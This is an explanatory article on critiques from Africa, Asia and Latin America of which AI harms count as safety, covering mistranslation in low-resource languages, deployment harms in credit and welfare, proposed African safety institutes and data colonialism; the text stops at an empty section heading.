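# Non-Western and Global South critiques of which AI harms count as safety

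## What AI safety came to mean and who disputes it

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Since 2023, governments and companies working on AI safety have concentrated on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and on a fairly short list of dangers: help with weapons, cyberattacks, deception and loss of human control. Scholars, campaigners and officials in Africa, Latin America and Asia dispute this focus. Many agree that the listed dangers are serious, but some object to what the list leaves out, and others to where the testing happens or who drew up the list.

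Critics often illustrate the argument with errors in machine translation of Tigrinya, a language spoken by between 7 and 9 million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) reported that machine translation had turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides", smallpox into syphilis and gonorrhoea into diabetes. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) uses the same error to argue that a model can pass every frontier safety evaluation and still do harm somewhere else. Suppose a government laboratory finds that a model will not help anyone build a weapon. A clinic then uses the model to write instructions in Tigrinya, a language the laboratory never tested, and a patient reads that the drip contained insecticide. The laboratory's finding is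 still correct, because it concerned only weapons.

In *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages*, Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues (2025) found the errors by running sentences from existing medical datasets through a publicly available translation system. Unlike the example, their test involved no patients and used a translation tool rather than a recently safety-tested frontier chatbot.

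A small Nigerian comparison suggests that the difference matters. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) put matched questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis to six models in English and in Hausa, a language of northern Nigeria and the Sahel with tens of millions of speakers. Two Hausa speakers scored the answers against Nigerian treatment guidelines, from 2 for a correct answer to −1 for a harmful one. Five small models that can run offline averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. The one frontier model fell only from 2.00 to 1.75, and the scorers judged none of its answers harmful. The evidence is thin, with 128 answers and a single frontier model, but it suggests that small, cheap models that no safety institute examines are more dangerous to patients than frontier models.

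Hausa is also an easier case than many languages. *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (Bansal, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial systems on pandemic-related text in 36 languages, and the systems consistently had trouble with Dinka, Nigerian Fulfulde and Kanuri. The two lighter models tested from Google and Anthropic could translate from Tigrinya but not into it, the direction a Tigrinya-speaking patient needs.

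### How safety became a matter for governments

Researchers worked on AI safety long before ministers took it up at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) recounts that AI safety institutes then appeared in the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada. These are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Several have since replaced "safety" with "security" in their names. When Segun and colleagues wrote, no African country had such an institute, though Kenya takes part in the institutes' international network.

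According to Orembo, the institutes mostly ask whether a model can assist with biological or chemical weapons, enable cyberattacks, deceive the people evaluating it or act autonomously in unsafe ways. They often see a model before its release, but only through voluntary arrangements with its developer. The United Nations panel adds that government experts mainly receive the test data developers choose to share. What an institute learns about a model therefore depends on its government's concerns and on what the developer will share, and a health ministry in a country without an institute has no control over either.

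Frontier AI is a relative term. Segun and colleagues define it as models and systems that break new ground in technological possibility. A model can therefore drop out of the category as newer models surpass it, without becoming any safer, and people may go on using it for years. The category is also geographically narrow. According to the United Nations panel, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35 and those in the rest of the world 13.

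Most definitions of "AI safety" cover a wide range of harms. Segun and colleagues include security, ethical, socioeconomic, environmental, technical and existential harms, though they tie all of these to frontier models. Brookings' *A new writing series re-envisioning AI safety through global majority perspectives* likewise describes the field as covering both immediate problems, such as algorithmic bias, and existential threats. It argues that a Western-centred discussion tends to put abstract future scenarios ahead of present harms.

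Harms left out of a definition of safety can also be classified as ethical issues. Under this distinction, safety concerns whether a system behaves reliably, while ethics concerns whether the system and the society around it are just. The University of Cape Town's *AI Safety in Africa* (2025) describes the distinction but doubts that it holds in practice. Surveillance of activists and false health rumours during an epidemic, for example, involve both safety and power. Talk of risk to "humanity" also treats people as a single group, although their exposure to harm and their means of preventing it differ greatly from place to place.

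### The three categories of the International AI Safety Report

The nearest thing to an official list of AI risks is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley Park and which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, sort the risks of general-purpose AI into three categories. Malicious use covers people who employ AI to do harm. Malfunctions are failures of the system itself, from invented facts to scenarios in which it operates outside anyone's control. Systemic risks result from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy. (The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, for models that could cause harm on a large scale.)

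The second edition kept the first edition's categories but changed their contents. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the first edition, lists what that edition contained.

| Category | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content, manipulation of public opinion, cyber offence, biological and chemical attack | AI-generated content and crime, influence and manipulation, cyberattack, biological and chemical risks |
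| Malfunctions | Reliability, bias, loss of control | Reliability, loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market, global divide in AI research and development, market concentration, environment, privacy, copyright | Labour market, human autonomy |

The 2025 column includes many of the harms that critics say the frontier agenda ignores, among them the global research divide, market concentration, environmental damage and privacy. The dispute at that point was largely about which of the listed risks got a test, a budget or a rule. Critics have a stronger case with the 2026 column. Bengio and colleagues state that they narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and that bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright dropped out as a result. They argue that rigorous analysis helps most where uncertainty is greatest, and that the United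 Nations panel would look at the broader concerns.

Bengio also co-chairs that panel, with Maria Ressa of the Philippines, so this is an unequal division of labour more than a snub. The institutes with pre-release access to frontier models test for roughly the dangers on the narrow list. The broad list went to a panel whose mandate is to synthesise and analyse existing research, and there is little research on many of these harms in many of these countries.

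People can also accept all three categories and still disagree about who the dangerous actors are. Segun and colleagues adopt the 2025 categories for their account of African risks and call the report the gold standard in the field, but they include much under malicious use that the 2026 edition's headings would not suggest. They count governments among the malicious users, citing Uganda, where police said facial recognition cameras had helped them track down and arrest more than 836 suspects, and where activists feared for their rights. They also include the influence of American and Chinese technology companies over African infrastructure.

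### Global South and non-Western

The Global South is a political grouping, without agreed boundaries, of the poorer and formerly colonised countries of Africa, Latin America, Asia and the Pacific. Png (2022), in *At the Tensions of South and North*, finds the term useful for building solidarity but poor at describing differences, because the countries it covers have divergent regimes, incomes and ideologies. Some people in these countries hope AI will let them skip stages of development, while others see a new colonialism. The term also leaves out poor and excluded people in rich countries. Anthony, Sharma and Noor (2024), in *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, therefore use "Global South" for states and institutions and "Global Majority" for people and communities disadvantaged by historical differences in power, wherever they live.

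"Non-Western" and "Global South" are different categories, and a country can fit either one without the other. Japan, South Korea and Singapore are non-Western and rich, and each has its own safety institute. South Korea and Singapore are also former colonies, so a colonial past does not by itself place a country in the Global South. Someone in Tokyo who objects that chatbots carry American assumptions about family or politeness is making a non-Western critique that is not about poverty. Argentina and Brazil belong to the Global South but share their main languages and much of their legal tradition with Europe.

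China is the hardest country to place in this dispute. It builds frontier models and hosts about 15% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, second to the United States with 75%. Yet its government presents China as a developing country and speaks for developing countries in international forums. Png notes that observers have called its programme of digital investment abroad everything from neocolonialism to a viable alternative to Western domination. Segun and colleagues describe Chinese and American strategies together as something of a "digital land grab", and mention Huawei's plan to invest $430 million in African data centres. African critics may well disagree with China about who should own infrastructure, even though China often sides with them on which governments should get a say.

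### Three complaints that travel together

Speakers at summits often say, without elaborating, that the safety agenda ignores the Global South. This claim can mean at least three things, and each requires a different remedy.

One critique is that the definition of AI safety leaves out some harms. Anthony and colleagues describe how companies pay workers in Kenya, India and the Philippines to review hundreds of items a day, some showing murder or child abuse, often with little or no counselling. The work harms them before anyone deploys the model, even if the model then performs perfectly. Neither edition of the International AI Safety Report has a heading for this harm. Widening the definition would include it, but a safety agenda that covers every injustice in the supply chain may lose whatever priority the word "safety" gave it. Defenders of a narrow definition can also argue that labour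 law already covers these workers, though critics can answer that the law is weakest where the companies hire.

Some harms are recognized as safety problems but nobody measures them. The Tigrinya error is one example. A wrong medical translation is a reliability failure, which already counts as a malfunction, so no one needs a new theory of safety to object to it, but there was no test for it. More than 7,000 languages exist, and the United Nations panel finds that the infrastructure for developing and evaluating models reflects only a small fraction of them. According to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South*, Abhishek Singh of India's AI Mission said at the launch of a Global South research network that everyone agrees on the need for safe AI, but that the tools and benchmarks are difficult to build, especially for multilingual settings. Money and expertise would help a great deal. The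 shortfall is also partly domestic. Segun and colleagues report that only 26.8% of the African states measured showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI.

The remaining complaint is that the people who bear a harm had no part in deciding what to do about it. The United Nations panel cites a count of 118 countries, most in the Global South, that take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. Orembo reports that a delegate from Pakistan said at a United Nations meeting in Geneva in July 2026 that a small group of countries and companies is writing the safety standards. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda nominated experts to the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report, but that panel gave only technical feedback, and nearly every institution listed for the report's writers is European or North American.

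Meeting one of these complaints does not meet the others. A laboratory in California could test a model thoroughly in Tigrinya without asking any Tigrinya speakers what to test for. A government could win its seat and still have no laboratory. Png uses the phrase "paradox of participation" for cases where inclusion goes ahead but the structural harms continue. A country with both a seat and a laboratory might also decide that biological weapons are a greater concern than translation.

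### Four views

These complaints have led to four positions, which conflict with one another as well as with the frontier agenda. Some critics, including Orembo, hold that safety must cover deployment risks, which arise when particular institutions use a system on particular people, as well as model risks, which come from what the system can do. A second group, drawing on the history of colonialism, counts taking data, labour and minerals from poorer countries as a harm in itself, however well the finished model behaves. Many governments fear exclusion more than either of these harms. In a foreword to the 2026 edition of Bengio and colleagues' report, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, tied safety in the Global South to inclusion and fair access to computing power and data. Some researchers from the Global South put catastrophic risk first, arguing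 that an engineered pandemic or a large cyberattack would do the most damage in the countries least able to absorb it.

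## The view that safety must cover harm after deployment

In July 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told a meeting in Geneva that once countries agree on how to test AI systems, measure risk and assign responsibility, safety travels with the technology. Liz Orembo of Research ICT Africa, who sits on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy, answered later that month that countries have not yet agreed on what safety is. Orembo wrote that most international effort goes into model risks, such as deception and help with weapons, and that far less attention goes to deployment risks, which include discrimination, exclusion, surveillance, failures in untested languages, and automated decisions that people cannot challenge.

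Orembo calls the frontier dangers legitimate and does not ask anyone to stop testing for them, but argues that a government can do all of that testing well and still know little about what a system will do in a Kenyan bank or welfare office.

### Orembo's argument

Laid out in steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Whether an AI system harms people depends on the institutions that use it and the society around them, as well as on what the model can do.
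2. The usual tools of AI safety assume working courts, regulators and a free press.
3. In many African countries these institutions are weaker than in the countries that designed the tools.
4. So a model that passes its safety tests in one country can still do harm in another.

Few people would dispute that harm depends on institutions. Anthony and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts whether a patient has tuberculosis. Its developers have to choose between fewer false alarms and fewer missed cases, since reducing one usually increases the other. The better choice depends partly on the clinic. If a second test is quick and free, a false alarm means a few anxious days for the patient. But if the nearest laboratory is a day's travel away, a false alarm may cost the patient a week's wages, and a patient whom the model wrongly clears may never come back.

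The argument depends more on the claim about safety tools. Orembo lists what these tools depend on: functioning courts, data protection authorities with real powers, reliable electricity and connectivity, formal labour markets that generate records, and journalists and campaigners strong enough to expose failures. Suppose a lender publishes a transparency report disclosing that its scoring model rejects women more often than men. In a country with these conditions, a newspaper may pick up the figure, a regulator may open a case and a court may order the lender to stop. Orembo writes that the surrounding institutions "convert disclosure into consequences". Without them, the lender publishes the report and carries on as before. Risk tiers, which put stricter legal duties on riskier uses, likewise do little without inspections, as do voluntary commitments when nobody notices that a company has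 broken them.

Redress is even harder to get when the vendor is foreign. According to Anthony and colleagues, multinational technology companies tend to keep their policy and responsible-AI teams at headquarters, often in the United States, while regional offices handle sales and operations. A customer in the Global South who complains about an algorithm reaches someone whose job has little to do with algorithms and who may be unable to help even if they want to.

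Orembo offers little evidence on how weak the institutions are. Segun and colleagues count 36 of Africa's 54 countries with data protection laws and 39 with laws on cybersecurity or cybercrime, but say enforcement of data protection remains a problem. Le360's *Africa's AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* likewise describes legislation advancing faster than its implementation. The index in that title is the Global Index on Responsible AI, whose second edition compares 135 countries. Financial Nigeria reports that the index found many governments adopting principles without the institutions, disclosure requirements and redress mechanisms to protect people. The weakest area was governments' own use of AI in public services such as welfare, healthcare and policing, according to EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect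 People*.

All of this fits Orembo's claim about Africa, but it also fits much of the rich world. Anthony and colleagues describe commercial algorithms that the United States government used in healthcare decisions, where racial bias cut the number of Black patients identified for necessary care by more than half. They conclude that the common factor is who has the power to raise the alarm and get redress. Orembo concedes that northern institutions are imperfect and makes only a comparative claim, which is plausible. But Orembo does not estimate the size of the difference, which matters to anyone deciding how much safety work should move from models to institutions.

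The conclusion follows from the premises, though the word "certified" is questionable. Orembo warns of systems "certified as safe" in one part of the world that cause harm in another, but a frontier evaluation is narrower than a certificate. The problem arises when a ministry or a hospital treats the evaluation as a general clearance. This could easily happen, but Orembo names no buyer who has done it.

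### Credit, identity and welfare

Orembo's main cases are a credit-scoring system that quietly excludes informal workers, a digital identity programme that citizens cannot meaningfully refuse, and an automated welfare system with no avenue for appeal. Orembo describes each in a single clause and does not name the system, the country or the number of people harmed, so the cases are best read as types of harm. They differ in how much the AI model contributes to the outcome.

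A credit-scoring model trained on payslips and bank statements has little information about a market trader who applies for a loan, and it may treat missing records as a sign of risk. Segun and colleagues cite a warning that such systems could entrench exclusion if they ignore informal economic practices. They also repeat what they call an anecdotal account of loan software in South Africa that rejected more applications from Black women because its historical data had left them out. The lender may never discover that it wrongly rejected someone, because an applicant who gets no loan leaves no repayment record to check the model against.

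A compulsory identity system can harm people even if its software matches every face and fingerprint correctly, because citizens who do not trust the government with that information must still hand it over to see a doctor or collect a pension. Greater accuracy can even increase the harm. Segun and colleagues report that activists in Zimbabwe fear the authorities could use facial recognition cameras in the city of Bulawayo for surveillance. Cameras that recognise more people correctly would be more effective for that purpose, a risk that accuracy benchmarks do not measure.

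The welfare case sits somewhere in between. The model makes mistakes, as any model would, and the office determines how many of them last.

A hypothetical example shows how much appeals can matter. Suppose 100,000 people apply for a benefit in each of two countries, and both governments use the same model, which decides 2% of cases wrongly, or 2,000 in each country. Appeals correct 75% of the errors in the first country, leaving 500, but only 5% in the second, leaving 1,900. If the model also performs worse in the second country because applicants there differ from the people in its training data, and the error rate rises to 8%, there are 8,000 errors. Appeals then correct 400 and leave 7,600.

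| Error rate (invented) | Errors left where appeals fix 75% | Errors left where appeals fix 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 500 | 1,900 |
| 8% | 2,000 | 7,600 |

The number of uncorrected errors is the number of applicants times the error rate times the share of errors that appeals fail to fix. Because these factors multiply, a model that fits the population badly does the most damage where appeals are weakest. In the table, the worse error rate multiplies the harm by 4 and the weaker appeals multiply it by 3.8, so someone who tested only the model would miss a factor nearly as large as the one they measured. Improving the model alone would reduce uncorrected errors from 1,900 to 500 only if its error rate fell from 2% to about 0.5%. A government that buys its software from abroad may find it easier to hire people to hear appeals than to get the model improved.

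The higher error rate has occurred in practice. Anthony and colleagues report that when Tanzania's government wanted AI tools to help decide which roads to repair, the existing algorithms did not work well enough because they had been trained on smooth roads in the United States and Europe. More than 95% of Tanzania's roads are partially paved dirt roads. The government and a group of researchers labelled new local data by hand and trained an algorithm from scratch. The remedy for this deployment failure was a better model, which suggests that the two kinds of risk are harder to separate in practice than in theory.

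The appeal rates are harder to establish. The example also assumes that all errors are equally serious and all corrections are prompt, although a family that wins its appeal after eight months may already have sold its livestock. Real figures on how many wrong automated decisions people overturn in each country would support Orembo's argument better than more examples.

### *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*

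Segun and colleagues had argued for a wider agenda at greater length the year before. Their white paper has 25 authors, most of them at African institutions, and it reaches much the same conclusion as Orembo. They organize African cases under the International AI Safety Report's categories of malicious use, malfunction and systemic risk, whereas Orembo's distinction cuts across those categories.

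Their examples of malicious use include altered audio clips and automated accounts that spread false stories during Kenya's 2022 election, and fraudsters in Ghana who use deepfakes to impersonate relatives and ask for mobile money. OpenAI banned accounts belonging to a self-described youth organisation that had used ChatGPT to write comments around Ghana's presidential election. Malfunctions include unreliable electricity that could interrupt a diagnostic tool mid-task, and errors in content moderation. In 2020 Meta's algorithm wrongly flagged posts in the Middle East and North Africa 77% of the time, and during the war in Tigray the company's moderation let hate speech through. Their examples of systemic risk are that chatbots could take many of the jobs held by Kenya's almost two million digital workers, and that 15,000 tons of electronic waste arrive at the Agbogbloshie dump in Accra.

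The quality of this evidence varies. Kenya's figure of 840 million cyber threats in three months, for instance, does not separate attacks that used AI from the rest. Much of the list also has little to do with frontier models, although the paper opens by defining safety in terms of them. Facial recognition cameras and discarded hard drives are included only because the paper later adopts a broader understanding of safety as a "socio-technical discourse" about significant threats to people and the environment.

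The International AI Safety Report classifies loss of control as a malfunction. Segun and colleagues put "loss of control" under malicious use, beside militarisation. Their examples are armed groups that might hijack AI-enabled weapons, private military contractors who use AI without oversight, and extremists who make propaganda with open-source tools. All of these cases involve the wrong people controlling AI, rather than AI escaping human control.

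Extending the existing categories lets an African official raise a malfunction at an international meeting in terms that other governments already accept, without first having to win an argument about what safety means. But it also makes the African agenda depend on a list that other people edit. When the 2026 edition dropped bias and the environment, much of the paper's African evidence no longer had an official heading. Orembo's distinction does not depend on such a list, but no government has committed itself to it.

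The paper's figure of 26.8% for African states with concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability represents 11 of 41 countries and comes from the first edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI. A country counted if the index's researchers found evidence of a government framework, a government action or an initiative by anyone outside government, so a university project could qualify a country even if its government had done nothing. Only Kenya had evidence of all three, and its framework was a digital masterplan that called for a future national AI strategy. The researchers gathered their evidence between November 2021 and November 2023, so the figure fairly reflects how little African governments had done when AI safety became a diplomatic subject. It is a poor guide to late 2026 because it predates nearly all of the world's safety institutes and misses South Africa's draft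 policy framework of 2024.

Segun and colleagues finish with a five-point plan:

- ground AI policy in human rights, starting with the people most exposed to social and economic harm
- set up an African AI safety institute
- teach the public about AI, through schools, free courses and campaigns
- build an early-warning system for AI-generated disinformation, with tests in at least 25 African languages
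- hold a yearly African Union forum on AI safety and security, with a mandate of at least ten years

The forum's tasks would include reporting annually on incidents and gaps, and bargaining collectively with technology companies over terms and security. Together, 55 states might get concessions that Malawi or Togo could not get alone.

The early-warning system is riskier than the paper suggests. It would scan social media, messaging and radio in real time and alert journalists, peacebuilders and authorities to inflammatory content. The paper also recounts that Nigeria's government asked Twitter in 2022 for back-end access to delete posts it considered inappropriate or anti-government. A system that finds incitement in Oromo or Kiswahili could presumably also find dissent. By Orembo's reasoning, whether the system protects or endangers people depends on who receives the alerts and who can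 stop them from misusing the information. The plan covers these questions in much less detail than the technology.

### Who can test a model now

The international network of AI safety institutes dates from November 2024. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute, lists its members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only member in Africa and the only one in the Global South. In December 2025 the members removed "safety" from the network's name, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

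Other large countries of the Global South are further along in setting up AI safety institutes than the membership list suggests. *Exploring AISIs for the Global South*, from the Centre for Communication Governance at a Delhi law university, includes India, Brazil and China alongside Kenya in its survey of existing and upcoming institutes. The paper argues that newcomers probably cannot simply copy the northern model, because they will have less money and fewer specialists, and are starting when several established institutes are turning from safety towards innovation.

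Joining the network does not give an institute access to unreleased models, which depends on voluntary arrangements with developers. Orembo conflates membership with access in saying that countries outside the network miss the chance to test foreign systems. Members mainly share methods, and they publish some of them. At a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, they completed their first guide to good practice, which covers how to choose benchmarks, how to draw out what a model can really do and how to keep results comparable. They wrote it for evaluators outside government, so a laboratory in Kampala can use it too. Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025), in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, see another disadvantage for absent countries, arguing that governments use these forums to pass on risk information that they would not otherwise share.

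Testing for deployment risk requires different access from testing a model before release. Evaluators who want to know whether a model will help with a weapon need to see it while it can still be withheld. A credit or welfare system can cause harm only in use, so investigators need its decisions, the data on the people it turned down and the record of appeals. Banks and ministries hold these records, and a government can order them to disclose them without permission from a company in California. In this respect, the critics' programme is more feasible for African governments than the frontier programme, provided that they are willing to let someone examine their own systems.

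The network has moved some way towards the critics' position. UK AISI reports that Singapore's institute has published advice on testing whole AI systems, not just models, using realistic test environments and representative data, and examining both the results and how the system reaches them. An evaluator who followed this advice might well discover that a scoring tool fails informal workers, but the advice would not obviously lead anyone to check whether rejected applicants can complain to a person.

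### Proposals for an African institute and a southern network

Nearly everyone who holds this view wants a regional African testing body. Orembo would run it through the African Union, because 54 countries with very different capacities cannot each build one. Orembo would also give a formal role to civil society groups, which often encounter harms long before those harms appear in official reports. Segun and colleagues want an institute that tests locally developed models, studies risks in the region and secures enough computing power to evaluate frontier models as well. Securing that computing power will be expensive, since Africa hosts less than 1% of the world's supercomputers by the figures they cite.

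Wiaterek and colleagues want to move more quickly, because national AI governance plans take a year or two to carry out and the technology will keep advancing in the meantime. They would start with a temporary working group of existing African experts, who could represent the continent abroad immediately, and follow it with a permanent task force to check deployed models against safety standards. As countries built their own units, the task force would become a forum for exchanging results. They chose the Africa AI Council, which a summit in Kigali endorsed in April 2025, as the host. The choice is awkward because they expect the council to concentrate on building an AI industry and to avoid positions heavy on regulation, so the safety experts might end up reporting to the people whose products they were testing.

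The nearest thing to an institute so far is a laboratory at the University of Cape Town, announced in AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025). The Global Center on AI Governance is a partner, and Canada's development research agency and Britain's foreign ministry provide funding. The hub's official definition of AI safety emphasises technical solutions that make systems operate reliably, which is closer to the northern institutes' usage than to Orembo's. Omelo's *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre* reports that the new centre aims to reduce African businesses' dependence on outside assessments.

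The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which joins research groups across continents, launched in New Delhi in February 2026 (Digital Watch, *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*, 2026). Its founders include Digital Futures Lab in India, a centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, ITS Rio in Brazil and the Global Center on AI Governance. Urvashi Aneja, who directs Digital Futures Lab, said that many countries are unlikely to have their own oversight institute soon, and that organisations close to where people use AI can find risks that laboratory tests miss.

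The network announced five projects: multilingual benchmarks, a classification of gender-related harms for recording incidents, guidance on public procurement, evaluation methods that cover effects on labour markets, and an assessment of health information systems. It has since announced a Global South AI Safety Report, which it hopes to publish before the 2027 AI summit in Switzerland. According to Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32* (2026), the report will track how AI spreads in these countries, catalogue harms specific to their circumstances and identify where existing safety frameworks fall short. This would supply some of the evidence that Orembo's argument lacks.

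So many bodies may not all be able to find staff. At the New Delhi launch, Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the Madras centre, noted that several AI safety networks were starting up at once and asked them to coordinate. The people involved already overlap heavily. The Global Center on AI Governance produces the responsible AI index, led the white paper that cites the index, and helped found both the Cape Town hub and the southern network. Wiaterek and Abungu also co-wrote the white paper. The calls for an African institute in several publications therefore come partly from the same people.

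### Does everything bad become a safety problem?

A welfare office that hears no appeals would treat people unjustly whether it used a clerk, a spreadsheet or a neural network. If its failings count as an AI safety problem just because it uses AI, it is hard to say what would not count. Critics' lists of harms can be long. At the New Delhi launch, Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, included environmental harm, bias and misinformation. Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026) reports that in another session the same day, Thigo added systems that create dependency and systems that extract African data while the value goes elsewhere. No institute could test for all of this, and officials who hear that everything is a safety problem may reasonably return to their earlier, shorter list.

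One reply is to limit AI safety to harms that arise from the AI system's life cycle. The Centre for Communication Governance's *Operationalising AI Safety* recommends identifying the risks specific to each stage of that cycle. Under this kind of approach, a harm counts as a safety issue if someone can trace it to a decision about the system, such as what data went into it, where its developers tested it or what a buyer used it for. A rough test is whether changing or removing the system would change the harm.

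Orembo's cases pass to different degrees. The credit case passes easily, since different data or a different model would change who gets a loan. The welfare case passes in part. An unjust welfare office would be unjust without AI, but a clerk can make an exception for an individual applicant, whereas a model repeats the same mistake for every similar applicant until someone corrects it. Compulsory digital identity mostly fails. The compulsion is a legal decision and would remain if officials checked paper cards by hand, although automatic matching may make it cheaper to enforce. The objection is therefore right about digital identity and much of Thigo's list, but it does not defeat the credit and welfare cases.

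The frontier agenda also depends on background conditions more than it may appear to. A model that could help someone spread a disease is more dangerous in a country that detects outbreaks late, and judging how much help is tolerable requires assumptions about the police, laboratories and hospitals that would respond. The two cases still differ, because an evaluator can learn something useful about a model's weapon-making ability in a laboratory, while no equivalent test exists for an appeals process.

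For that reason, it may make sense to accept most of what Orembo says about harm while leaving other bodies to address it. CIPESA, an African digital rights organisation, took this approach in its 2026 comments on Kenya's draft guidance on AI. It asked for automated decisions about credit, healthcare, social protection and several other matters to be reviewed by a person with real authority to overturn them. It also asked for summaries of impact assessments to be published on a public register before a high-risk system goes into use. Data protection officials could enforce all of these measures without classifying them as AI safety.

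The critics' best answer is that the safety label brings money and attention. Governments have built institutes, signed arrangements with developers and held summits in the name of AI safety, and an understaffed data protection office gets none of that. Governments can also use procurement to address these harms without settling whether they count as safety, which is partly why the southern network made procurement one of its projects. Aneja described it as a lever governments can use to shape the market. A ministry buying a welfare system can refuse to pay until the vendor has tested it on local applicants, and can budget for appeals staff in the same contract.

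## The view that extracting data, labour and resources is a safety harm

Scholars who draw on the history of colonialism hold that companies harm people in poorer countries while building AI, before anyone uses it. They start from the worker in Nairobi who read descriptions of child abuse so that a model would learn to avoid them. A well-written contract can protect people who apply for a benefit next year, but it does nothing for that worker. Part of the harm is data extraction, which means taking data, or the labour that prepares it, from people who have little say in its use and little share in the proceeds. The rest comes from mining and from the power and water that data centres consume.

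### The comparison with colonialism

Birhane (2020), in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa*, argues that colonial governments took control of societies by force, while technology companies take it by owning the infrastructure they run on. In 2016, for example, Facebook announced that it was mapping the population density of most of Africa from satellite images, and spoke of humanitarian aid and of connecting the unconnected. In Birhane's view, the company had given itself the authority to decide what counts as knowledge about where Africans live. Birhane borrows the idea of conquest by declaration from Shoshana Zuboff's book on surveillance capitalism. In such a conquest, a newcomer announces a claim, acts as though it were valid, and waits for everyone else to accept it.

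The map is a weak example of harm, since Birhane names nobody it hurt and a vaccination campaign could use such a map. Lending apps are a better example. Birhane describes lenders who record borrowers' browsing histories, locations and spending on phone credit, and use these records to decide who gets a loan. Birhane argues that talk of "mining" a "data-rich continent" treats these people as raw material that is free to take.

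This puts Birhane at odds with critics who worry mainly about harm after deployment. They complained that credit-scoring models rate market traders without payslips as risky. A lender can fix that by collecting more data on the traders, such as phone records, but Birhane objects to that collection.

Birhane criticises only the business model of the large technology companies, and does not reject AI, or even AI from the West. The paper praises a model that a Kenyan researcher and her team built to spot disease in cassava plants.

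### Data colonialism and unfair trade

The media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias (2018), in *Data colonialism*, define the term more precisely as an order in which companies continuously appropriate human life as data and profit from it, as colonial powers once appropriated territory and resources. In *Today's colonial "data grab" is deepening global inequalities*, Couldry and Mejias (2024) compare the old land grab with the present capture of people's lives for commercial profit.

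In ordinary unfair trade, a farmer who sells three dollars' worth of coffee beans for one dollar loses two dollars, and a better price would fix that. When an app records where the same farmer goes and whom the farmer calls, there may be no sale at all, because the company treats the records as its own as soon as they exist. The company can also use them later to raise the farmer's insurance premium or refuse a loan, a power that a coffee buyer does not gain by buying beans. It would keep that power even if it paid the farmer a fair price for the data.

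In practice, the line between taking and trade is blurrier. A borrower who accepts an app's terms has agreed to something, however grudgingly, and receives a loan. Much of what critics call extraction is trade, since annotators sell their labour and mining companies sell ore, though often on terrible terms. On a strict reading, data colonialism therefore covers only the data, not the labour or the ore.

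The definition applies to phone users in London as much as in Lagos. The main difference in poorer countries is where the money and control end up. Png notes that many African countries have no national data centre, so companies keep sensitive records about their populations on servers abroad, in Ireland for example. South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) warns that developing countries may come to depend on foreign AI trained on their own national data. For example, a health ministry could hand over patient records and later pay to use the diagnostic tool built from them.

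Regulation is another difference. Png describes companies testing early versions of their products where the law is weakest, such as Cambridge Analytica, which worked on elections in Kenya and Nigeria before working on them in Western democracies. But Png's other example is Palantir's predictive policing system in New Orleans, so weak protection does not closely follow national borders either.

### What decolonial writers want done

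Early proposals addressed the people who build AI. *Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) looks for "coloniality" in the technology, meaning patterns of power that outlast colonial rule, and offers three tactics. Engineers should question their field's assumptions as part of their technical work. The powerful should learn from people at the margins instead of always teaching them. Both groups should renew their emotional and political ties, so that builders feel some solidarity with the people their systems affect. A laboratory could adopt all three tactics without giving up any money or control, which may explain why Png's later work turns to institutions.

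In that later work, Png sets out three roles for people and governments in the Global South: challenging rules that exclude them; acting as experts on which harms matter, since they live with the results; and supplying other ways of governing, through cooperation between southern countries or joint decision-making with affected communities. Png does not assume that governments and citizens will agree. When Kenya's government built a national digital identity system, the Nubian Rights Forum and the Kenya Human Rights Commission took it to court over privacy and discrimination. A government that demands sovereignty over data may do so partly to use the data against its own citizens.

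Rachel Adams extended the argument to the world economy in *The New Empire of AI* (2024), which presents AI as a continuation of imperial history and a cause of growing inequality between countries. Adams is also a leading author of the African white paper on safety by Segun and colleagues, which cites the book to argue that AI's risks are universal but their distribution and impact will be unequal. The white paper also lists "data-colonial dependency" among the continent's risks, and is one of the few texts to present the colonial argument explicitly as a safety issue.

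### Annotators and moderators in Kenya

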